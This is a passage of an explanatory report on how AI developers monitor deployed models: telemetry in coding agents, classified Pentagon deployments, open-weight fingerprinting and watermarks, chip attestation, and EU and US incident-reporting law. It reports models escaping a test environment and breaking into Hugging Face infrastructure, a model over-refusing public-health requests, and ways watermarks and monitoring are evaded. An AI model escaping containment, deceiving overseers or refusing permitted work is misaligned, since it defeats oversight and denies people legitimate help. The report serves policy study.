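| Retention: how long the company keeps it | The "/privacy" command | No switch that ferstar reported |
| Training: whether models learn from it | "Improve the model" | "Optimise experience" |

A control on transmission makes controls on retention and training unnecessary for whatever it blocks, because a company can't keep or train on data it never receives. Those two controls can't replace it, because a password in an uploaded project still reaches someone else's server even if the company doesn't train on the project and deletes it a minute later. An intruder or an employee could have copied the password in that minute. For this reason The Hacker News advised Grok Build users to replace any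 password or key in the files or history the tool might have sent, regardless of what xAI had promised to delete.

Retention promises also tend to have exceptions. When Zhipu published ZCode's code, it announced that customers of its model service would soon be able to ask it not to keep their data. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reports that the company may still hold some data temporarily for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. Those exceptions are reasonable, and an AI developer that wanted to investigate misuse would need similar ones. But a customer who must be certain the company has no copy has to stop the data from being sent.

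Users can also test a transmission setting themselves by running the same task with the setting on and off and comparing the traffic, as cereblab did. They cannot test retention or training settings this way.

### When a capture isn't enough

Even a good capture shows only what a program sent during the test. Both companies could turn uploading on and off from their servers. xAI did this by sending its client an instruction, while Zhipu's client made an archive only if the server granted permission to upload. A user who tested either program while uploading was off would have found no uploads, though the company could have turned uploading on the next day.

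Encryption can also keep a network capture from showing what was uploaded. cereblab's proxy could read the project Grok Build sent because it was protected only by the encryption used in transit to xAI, which the proxy could remove. ZCode encrypted the archive itself before sending it, so the same proxy would have recorded only its size and destination. Zhipu had a legitimate reason to do this, since it kept Alibaba and anyone who broke into the storage from reading the code. But it also kept the code's owner from seeing what Zhipu had taken, so users who are told that an upload is encrypted should ask who holds the key.

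Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for upload routes without guessing from a compiled program. But 林 and 郑 note that published client code doesn't show what happens on the server, and that code released after a repair isn't evidence of what earlier versions did. They add that users normally install a ready-made program, and can't be sure it matches the published code unless someone can rebuild an identical copy from that code.

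林 and 郑 suggest that companies publish a list of the addresses their agents contact and the kinds of data they send, and keep a readable log of every upload on the user's machine. A developer that encrypts its safety signals could do both without giving anyone else access to the contents. The log would have to include a copy of the report saved before encryption. As with Microsoft's Diagnostic Data Viewer, a user would still need a traffic capture to find an upload missing from the log.

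## Classified networks and downloaded weights: systems the developer cannot see

Users of Grok Build and ZCode could have stopped the uploads by going offline, but they would also have lost access to the model, which ran on someone else's servers. Military customers can use a model without connecting to its developer, because they run it on classified networks separate from the public internet. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it offline on their own computer. To learn what happens in these settings, a developer needs a substitute for telemetry.

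### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company has three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. To enforce them, it relies mainly on where the models run and who watches them:

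- The models run only in the cloud.
- OpenAI runs its own safeguards there, including classifiers that it can update.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
- OpenAI puts no models on edge devices, which would include a computer on board a drone.

This architecture replaces telemetry. A soldier's laptop doesn't have to report anything, because each request must reach a server where the classifiers can examine it. The Department can't block OpenAI's check without losing the model, and it knew about the check before it signed. OpenAI can also update the classifiers to look for a kind of misuse that nobody had thought of in February.

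The ban on edge devices follows from the same design. A model on board a drone would have to keep working when the radio link failed, and OpenAI's classifiers could not examine its requests. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require such a model, so its cloud-only agreement rules them out. This argument is convincing for a weapon that has to work without a connection, but less so for one that sends images to a model in the cloud and acts on the answer. To prevent that use, OpenAI would depend on its classifiers and the contract.

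The contract permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. On 2 March the parties added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. A classifier would struggle to apply these terms. It can recognise a request to rank possible targets, but the request may not show whether an officer will review the ranking, and a list of phone locations may not show whose phones they are.

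OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" compliance therefore seems too strong, unless its cleared staff see much more than the requests. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement what those staff see, who reviews a flagged request, or whether any record of that request can leave the classified network. OpenAI could end the contract if the Department broke the terms, but it would first have to learn of the violation.

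The Department also had reason to prefer safeguards that seldom interfere. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that it wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a request revealed by a public records lawsuit. A classifier that flags requests for later review adds no refusals, so such a customer might accept it more readily than one that blocks them. Relations have evidently remained good, since the Pentagon also approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

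### Anthropic and the risk scores it can't read

Anthropic reached classified networks earlier and had much less visibility into its models' use there. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on those networks, and that the government used Claude for intelligence analysis, among other things. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

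In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On the day OpenAI reached its agreement, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, and to defend itself it had to describe how little it could see.

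In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has no ongoing access to Claude once the model is supporting military operations through a partner's platform. It can't operate or read any monitoring system there, or enforce its usage policy. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) described this as the lack of a "kill switch". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't read the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

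A monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt sent to Claude Gov, but it can't intervene, whereas the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Anthropic has no access to the scores, so it has only the Department's promise that its staff won't break the usage policy, even though the Department may hold a record that would help show whether they had.

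Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had a strong interest in denying that it controlled anything. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and had warned of "backdoors". But the government, which had just as strong an interest in showing that Anthropic had control, produced no evidence that the company had the technical means to do this, and later backed away from the argument. In its order of 27 August, the court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

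Anthropic seems to get what information it does have from people. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. In 2025 Anthropic also found out that the commercial version was refusing some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and worked with its partners to fix this. Customers have a reason to complain about refusals but not about a model helping them with something the policy forbids, so a developer that relies on conversations will hear much more about excessive caution than about misuse.

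In June 2026 Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike in Iran. Given the court filings, one would expect him to say this whether or not anyone had used Claude. The risk scores might not settle the question either, since a score for a prompt doesn't record what an officer did with the answer. An investigator would need the Department's records of the operation.

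The California court found one designation unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The upheld designation rests on a separate statute. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges thought the Department had enough grounds to see a security risk in the continued use of Claude in its systems. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options.

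Hiding safety reporting in a product for such customers could hurt the developer in a dispute like this one. If Michael had been right about the back doors, and a government engineer had found something like Claude Code's altered apostrophe in Claude Gov, Anthropic could have explained that it was looking for misuse, but it would have lost its best defence.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each criticised the other's approach. OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies for national security work. The California order describes a leaked memo in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI has the stronger argument on visibility, because its classifiers can at least catch crude violations that would go unnoticed under a policy nobody monitors.

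### Why weights send nothing

A model's weights are a very large file of numbers. They do nothing until a program loads them, converts the user's text into numbers, does the calculations and turns the results back into text. Only that program, or other software around it, can contact the developer. Zhipu, which publishes open-weight models under the name Z.AI, could receive customers' projects through ZCode because ZCode was its own client. Someone who downloads Zhipu's weights and runs them in a different program sends the company nothing.

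Agents complicate this slightly, because a model that can run commands could send a message through the program around it. A developer could in principle train a model to report misuse this way. But the program would have to carry out the command, and its owner could log it, refuse it or disconnect the computer. The owner could also train the model to stop reporting. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed attempts to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge. Reporting behavior would probably be at least as easy to remove, and users who discovered it would call it a back door.

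Losing sight of the model matters more because the developer can't recall it. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open-weight model works only where the people running the model install it. They also note that ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular task, can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. The person who did the fine-tuning may not notice, and the developer will not hear about it.

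### What a developer can still find out

Several methods give a developer some information about a model it has released:

| Method | What the developer needs | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | A way to put questions to the suspected model | A service probably runs this model or a descendant | Who uses the service, or for what |
| Watermark in the weights | A copy of the file | The file probably descends from this model | Whether anyone has used it |
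| Watermark in the output | The text, image or sound | The model probably produced it | Who asked for it |
| Monitoring of public hosts | Access to the hosts' pages | Which modified versions are on offer | Private copies, and what people do with any copy |
| Abuse of a similar served model | Records from that model's servers | What kinds of misuse people attempt | How common they are on private computers |

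The simplest fingerprint that Bengio and colleagues describe is a model's answer to "Who are you?", in which it gives its name and version. An operator who wants to hide the model's origin can easily override that answer. A better fingerprint is a strange reply that the developer has trained the model to give to a secret question. If an online chatbot gives the same reply to that question, it is probably running that model.

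Developers can also place a pattern in the weights themselves. Even without one, researchers can sometimes compare two files and tell whether one is a fine-tuned version of the other. This could help after police seize a computer or a customer reports a suspicious service, but someone has to obtain the file first. A determined person can defeat both methods, according to Tse and colleagues, though the effort required makes anonymous misuse harder.

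Text watermarks work statistically. In one common method, the program generating the text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves, and slightly favours one half. It divides them differently each time, so the reader notices nothing odd. An ordinary 200-word passage would contain about 100 favoured words by chance. If a passage of that length contains 140, the odds of that being chance are less than one in ten million, and anyone with the key can conclude that the text is almost certainly watermarked.

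On a served model, the developer's servers apply this watermarking bias. With an open-weight model, a program on the user's computer applies it, and the user can delete that step. Researchers have tried to train the bias into the weights, but users can remove that too by fine-tuning or editing the weights, so the absence of a watermark doesn't prove anything about a text's origin. Bengio and colleagues add that people can forge watermarks, which could lead an investigator to blame the wrong model.

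Public hosts such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, offer a broader view. Anyone can search them for versions advertised as having their safeguards removed, and researchers have begun to map which models descend from which. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model and forget it while another makes it available to thousands. Some copies also circulate on dark-web forums, where the developer probably has no download count.

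Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can see much more, because the requests arrive on their servers. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people will use them through such a company. Tse and colleagues regard customer identity checks and monitoring, by these companies and by the platforms that distribute models, as the main remaining means of control. These measures will miss groups that can afford their own hardware, which are also the groups best able to retrain a frontier model for harm.

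A developer can also study abuse of a similar model that it runs on its own servers. If people try to use that model to write convincing fraudulent emails, others are probably trying the same with the downloaded one. But the frequencies may differ greatly, because people who fear detection have a good reason to choose the downloaded model. The most serious misuse may therefore be less common on the developer's servers, just as users who agree to telemetry may include few misusers.

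A developer that serves a model before releasing its weights can delay the release if misuse appears, so evidence of misuse is more useful then than after the release. In 2026, Z.AI had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then let other people use it on servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

All these methods can intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad tracking of models could amount to surveillance of legitimate research. Fingerprints and watermarks in weights are less intrusive than monitoring every request, because they don't have to identify the person using the model.

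### Reports that stay with the customer

A customer that won't allow a live connection may still be willing to keep a record. PTC's *Phone Home Data Collection* describes such an arrangement for Codebeamer AI, an add-on to one of the company's engineering products. If PTC hosts the software, the program sends PTC a short report every 30 days. If the customer hosts it, the program writes the report to a file on the customer's system. The report includes the version of the add-on, the number of users and the time of collection, but no prompts. The customer's file also omits the organisation's identity.

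PTC publishes the file's location and suggests administrators use it for audits and troubleshooting. It doesn't describe a procedure for sending the file to PTC, and nothing in the file is a safety signal. But an AI developer could extend the idea. A classifier on the customer's server could count suspicious requests and record when someone turned off a safeguard, and the program would write a readable summary each month. The customer would check the summary, remove anything secret, and decide whether to send it, either by email or on a disc carried out of a sealed building.

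A customer-held record would suit Claude Gov, which already records risk scores that Anthropic can't read. The Department could release monthly totals without revealing any prompts, though it might consider even the totals sensitive. A participant at one of Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to monitor AI in a secure setting with no outside connection, a problem the researchers list among the field's difficulties. A customer-held record lets someone on the inside do the monitoring, but leaves open how much they will tell the developer.

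The arrangement works best when the customer and the developer want the same thing. A bank, for example, wants to catch an employee who uses its model for fraud, though it may not need the developer's help. An organisation that is itself misusing the model will withhold the file or edit it before sending it.

Checksums can make edits to a log harder to hide. Each entry would include the checksum of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would break every later link. The customer could still rebuild the whole chain, but if it had sent the latest checksum to an outside auditor each week, the auditor could tell whether old entries had been rewritten. The method can't detect requests that the customer never logged, and a customer that controls the server could run the model without the logging program.

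Honest customers may also be unable to share everything they would like to. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and that promises of privacy to business customers can also block sharing. Sharing only totals avoids much of this problem, but a developer can rarely use them to diagnose a fault.

It is also uncertain how well monitoring on the customer's side would work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* covers 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of them tested it in live use, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. A developer should try a local classifier on real customers' systems, with their agreement, before treating a log with no alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

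### Reports from the chip

Some proposals would move reporting into the hardware, where the owner would find it harder to interfere. Remote attestation lets a chip prove something about itself to a distant computer. The chip signs messages with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The message might give a checksum of the software the chip has loaded, or help establish where the chip is.

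*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a chip could show its location by replying to servers around the world that time its responses. Suppose a server in Singapore sends the chip a random number and gets it back, signed by the chip, four milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A slow reply shows little, because networks cause delays. The owner can also delay replies to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

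That holds only while the key stays inside the chip. An owner who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and expect chips would need better protection against tampering. Inspectors could count chips in data centres without any new technology, but their governments would need permission to send them. A chip that attests its location needs no visit and can reveal only the general area.

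A chip in an approved data centre can run a model with its safeguards removed, so verifying a chip's software is more relevant to safety than verifying its location. Scher and Thiergart write that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already offers a protected mode called Confidential Computing. Two parties could use it to ensure that a chip runs only code both have approved, and to check that a deployed model is the same one that evaluators tested. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. They also discuss adding a secure processor that could take snapshots of a chip's memory, in a casing that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. In 2024 they thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

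The political argument has mostly been about location, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know when smugglers divert them. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on export-controlled chips. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors. Nvidia denied that it did. In December 2025 the company said it was developing monitoring software that data centre operators could choose to install, and news reports said the software could also estimate a chip's location.

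Nvidia's system is optional, so it would help honest operators keep track of their chips but do little to expose smugglers, who would not install it. A mandatory system would cover more chips, but an owner could still disconnect them. Regulators could treat missing reports as a reason for an inspection. They could also require chips to stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue, much like the copy-protection scheme Halderman and Felten criticised, in which discs would stop playing without a recent list from a server.

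That would be a kill switch, and Nvidia has argued against building one. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that such a control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He contrasted it with the feature that lets people find or erase a lost phone, which is optional software that the owner controls. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can disable. But the security risk is real, because a stolen signing key or a faulty update could shut down hospitals' computers as well as smugglers'. A location report alone carries much less of that risk, provided the channel it uses can't also send commands to the chip.

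## The EU AI Act and US state laws: duties to monitor and report

Carmakers have to report certain crashes to the US government, but the other companies discussed so far mostly decided for themselves what to collect or negotiated it with their customers. The EU AI Act requires companies to monitor "high-risk" AI systems and report serious failures. High-risk uses include credit scoring, exam marking and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, sorting job applicants' CVs.

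The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it and is usually the provider's customer. If the deployer runs the system on its own servers, the deployer holds most of the evidence, but the provider has the main duty to report.

### Who has to collect what

Four articles matter most. The dates below are for a hiring tool.

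| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Customer | Monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale | 2 August 2026, on paper |
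| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026, on paper |

None of these articles requires telemetry. Article 12 requires the system to be able to keep a log, but the log can stay on the customer's server. A related article requires providers to keep logs only "to the extent" that they control them, and the same limit applies to customers.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a provider to find out about performance it can't observe directly. The provider must gather performance data "actively and systematically", so it can't just wait for complaints. But the article says only that customers "may" provide this data or that the provider may collect it from other sources, and it gives the provider no right to demand a customer's logs. A provider could meet the duty with telemetry or with a contract requiring the customer to send a monthly summary.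 How much the provider must do depends on the system's risks.

If customers have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties in Articles 12 and 26 now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys.

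The Omnibus did not list Articles 72 and 73 among the provisions it postponed. Under the amended Article 113, provisions without their own start date have applied since 2 August 2026. On a quick reading, providers of hiring tools already have to monitor those tools and report serious incidents.

In practice, Articles 72 and 73 probably don't apply, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed provisions. The Omnibus also exempts systems on the market before the postponed rules start, unless the provider significantly changes their design after that date. This exemption covers the whole Act except its outright prohibitions, so it includes Articles 72 and 73. It applies to every hiring tool on sale today, although providers and customers must bring systems intended for public authorities into line by August 2030.

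The exemption could last a long time. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. For software that its maker retrains every few months, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on how large a change counts as significant. A provider that wants to avoid the new duties has a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the tool safer.

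By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template. That gives providers of hiring tools three months to use it.

### What the Commission's guidance leaves out

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when and how to report serious AI incidents. The Commission's announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), invited comments until 7 November 2025, but the Commission does not seem to have published a final version of the guidance.

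A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider ordinarily has 15 days to report it, but only ten if someone has died, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which typically means the same unlawful practice in at least three member states. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can file an incomplete report first.

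The draft sets a shorter deadline for the customer, which must tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the customer takes over the provider's duties. This would be hard on a small company, which might have to investigate a system whose design it doesn't know.

The draft covers evidence only briefly. It warns providers not to alter log files or disable monitoring tools before informing the authorities, but doesn't explain how a provider can get logs that only its customer holds. Providers will have to settle that in their contracts with customers.

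This regime does not cover some of the products discussed earlier. Cars have their own safety legislation, so Article 73 would not apply to a crash involving a driver-assistance system. The Omnibus also moved machinery to separate rules, which must include similar monitoring and reporting duties by August 2028.

### Permission to read the customer's device

A provider that decides to use telemetry is also subject to Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the 2002 law best known for cookie banners. It requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information already there, to get the user's consent, unless the access is necessary to transmit a communication or strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. The rule covers all information, personal or not. In guidelines from 2024, Europe's data protection authorities treated it as access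 when a maker instructs its software to send data back, which is how most telemetry works.

A safety signal will rarely fit the exception. A hiring tool, for example, can sort CVs without reporting to its maker how many it rejected. The provider could argue that someone who buys a high-risk system is also asking for it to be safe, and that monitoring is part of the service. This argument has some force, but the exception depends on what the user asked for, and a maker could defend almost any telemetry in the same way, as Microsoft did with Windows. The provider's duty to monitor doesn't remove the need for consent either, because the amended AI Act expressly leaves the ePrivacy Directive and data protection law unaffected.

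The consent requirement is a fairly small obstacle for business customers. The directive protects the "subscriber or user", and a company can be a subscriber, so it can probably consent for its own servers when it signs the contract. A developer of a consumer product has to ask each household, so its data will have the gaps in coverage that come with opt-in telemetry.

Data protection law adds duties wherever a report concerns an identifiable person. An employer is responsible for its use of applicants' data because it decides why and how to use it. If the provider receives the same data to monitor its own product, it generally becomes responsible too, and needs its own legal ground, such as a legal obligation or a legitimate interest. The provider may collect only the data it needs, which favours sending it totals and leaving the CVs with the employer.

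The rules are strictest for the data most useful for detecting discrimination. Under Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, providers and customers may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. One condition is that no other party receives or gains access to the data. An employer can therefore check its own records for ethnic bias but can't rely on Article 4a to send those records to the provider, though a total for a large group should normally be safe to send. Gender isn't in the legal category of sensitive data, so the ordinary rules apply to it.

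Since September 2025, the Data Act has let customers who own or rent a connected product, such as a car or a robot vacuum, obtain the data its use generates and have the maker pass it to a third party. The maker needs a contract with the user before it uses the non-personal data. An owner like Harishankar could now demand much of the data that his vacuum was sending. But the Act covers connected products and the services tied to them, so it probably doesn't help an employer that has installed software on an ordinary server.

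In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen several of these rules. The proposal would add exceptions to the consent rule for personal data on people's devices, covering audience measurement and the security of a service or device. The security exception might cover a report that someone had broken into a system or disabled a safeguard. It probably would not cover reports of biased rankings or dangerous medical advice, which can occur on a secure machine. The proposal would also make it easier for makers to withhold trade secrets when users request data under the Data Act.

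These changes were in a separate bill from the Omnibus on AI and did not become law with it. A developer can't rely on the new exceptions unless that bill passes. The Commission has also promised joint guidelines with the data protection authorities on how the AI Act fits with data protection law, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### A hiring tool that starts rejecting women

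An invented example shows how the duties would work together. An employer in Lyon buys a new CV-sorting tool in early 2028, when all four articles apply, and runs it on its own servers. The employer receives 400 applications a week, half of them from women, and the tool normally passes 30 percent of women and men alike to a recruiter. On Monday 6 March, an update makes the tool mark down anyone with a gap in their employment history. The pass rate for women falls to 10 percent, which means the tool wrongly rejects about 40 women a week.

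At first nobody is likely to notice, because recruiters see only the applications that pass, and a rejected woman can't tell whether the other applicants were better. Suppose the tool has no telemetry, and on 15 May a recruiter realises that few women are reaching interviews. The employer searches its logs and finds the cause the same day, but by then the tool has wrongly rejected about 400 women.

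Now suppose the tool sends its provider one number a week, the share of applications that passed. On 13 March that number drops from 30 to 20 percent. With 400 applications, chance would almost never produce such a fall. But the provider can't tell from the number whether the tool has failed or the employer has advertised a job that attracted weaker applicants. It asks the employer to check the logs, and a week later they find the fault.

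| | No telemetry | One weekly number |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | 15 May, to a recruiter | 13 March, to the provider |
| Who holds the detailed logs | The employer | The employer |
| Cause found | 15 May | 20 March |
| Employer must tell the provider by | 16 May | Provider already knows |
| Last day for an ordinary report to the authority | 30 May | 4 April |
| Women wrongly rejected by then, if the employer stops using the tool once it finds the cause | About 400 | About 80 |

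The reporting deadline assumes that the period starts when the employer learns of the incident. Article 73 counts from the day that "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware", according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a copy of the legal text. A provider that learns of the incident a day after the employer might claim an extra day, but would be unwise to rely on it.

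It is unclear whether either of them would have to report. The European Commission gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender as an example of a serious incident, but also limits such reports to infringements "on a large scale". One employer in Lyon can't judge the scale, but the provider might discover that the pass rate has fallen at every customer that installed the update, which would also point to the update as the cause. If those customers were in three or more countries, the deadline might fall to two days. However, it is unclear whether job applicants' interests would count as the shared interests that a widespread infringement harms, because the draft's examples are public health, the environment and democratic institutions.

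The kind of error also matters. If the tool rejected good applicants at random, perhaps because it misread a file format, the employer would miss out on good hires but would probably have no serious incident to report. The single weekly number would be the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require the employer's logs.

Those logs may also embarrass the employer. If, against the provider's instructions, it had set the tool to penalise career gaps, the draft guidance would probably not treat the result as a reportable incident, and the employer would have a discrimination case to answer. It therefore has a motive to delay until it can delete the logs, which it must keep for at least six months. If nobody looked into the March rejections until October, the employer might already have lawfully deleted the records, and data protection law would have given it a reason to.

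The provider will want to repair the tool immediately, but the draft counts a software update among the changes that might spoil the evidence. The provider should therefore save a copy of the faulty version and inform the authority before it sends the repair. Otherwise, a provider that can update the tool remotely might remove the fault, and the best proof of it, before anyone outside the company has examined the tool. The employer can stop using the tool in the meantime.

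Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the rejected women about the fault. They may learn of it through an equality body. Under the amended Act, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for records, and the authority can demand those records from the provider or the employer.

If the provider had also developed the general-purpose model inside the tool, it would report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of the French authority. The employer would still answer to the French authority, so investigators would need the two regulators to share their findings.

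### Incidents with general-purpose models

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have had to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office. The duty applies wherever the model runs, so it can cover incidents involving an open-weight model on a stranger's computer.

Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that developers must supply details such as the dates and the resulting harm "to the best of the provider's knowledge". The code lists news reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources for learning of incidents elsewhere, and calls for developers to make it easy for customers to report. It doesn't call for telemetry, which is a realistic omission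 for models whose weights have been downloaded.

The first real test of these rules has come from incidents in the developers' own laboratories (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Whatever their outcome, these inquiries will reveal little about incidents on customer hardware, because a developer can investigate its own tests without a customer's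 permission.

The Omnibus takes account of differences in what developers can observe. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also requires reasonable safeguards from developers whose systems could foreseeably produce such images. The European Union's explanation of the ban lists tracking and reporting misuse as a possible safeguard for providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a website. A provider's duty to correct misuse depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it did so as open source.

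### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address much larger harms than biased hiring. Both concern frontier models, which California defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report incidents | Any developer of a frontier model | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
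| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers above the same revenue threshold | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two are theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights and loss of control over a model, when either leads to death or injury. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The last, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious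 injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York first passed a broader definition and then moved close to California's.

The Lyon employer's problem would not count under either law, and a company that only sells hiring software would rarely be a frontier developer anyway. Most of the safety signals an AI developer might want from customers, such as a disabled safeguard or a coding agent that deleted the wrong folder, would not count either.

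Neither law requires a developer to learn of incidents it can't see. Both reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, just as a US carmaker's deadline starts when it learns of a crash. A developer may therefore never have to report an attack that someone planned with a downloaded model.

SB 53 also requires developers above the revenue threshold to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it. A developer that promises to monitor its customers' systems therefore has to do so. But because it writes the framework itself, it can avoid that obligation by promising to monitor only its own servers. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state may learn of some before the developer does.

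## Chatbots on the developer's servers: where the comparison fails

Every message to ChatGPT or Claude passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can look for misuse without adding any reporting to the user's machine. That avoids most of the problems with telemetry, but users have almost no say in the monitoring and no way to watch it.

### From a message to a closed account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what people write and how they use their accounts. Some are classifiers that look for signs of violence or other misuse, and others compare material with lists of known items. If a system flags something, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding conversation, because a classifier can easily mistake crime fiction for plans to commit a crime. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, pass the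 case on or find a violation. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account and may close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.

OpenAI investigates a few cases more deeply and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a time.

Both companies keep conversations for a while so they can review them later. The periods below come from OpenAI's rules for its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers individual users.

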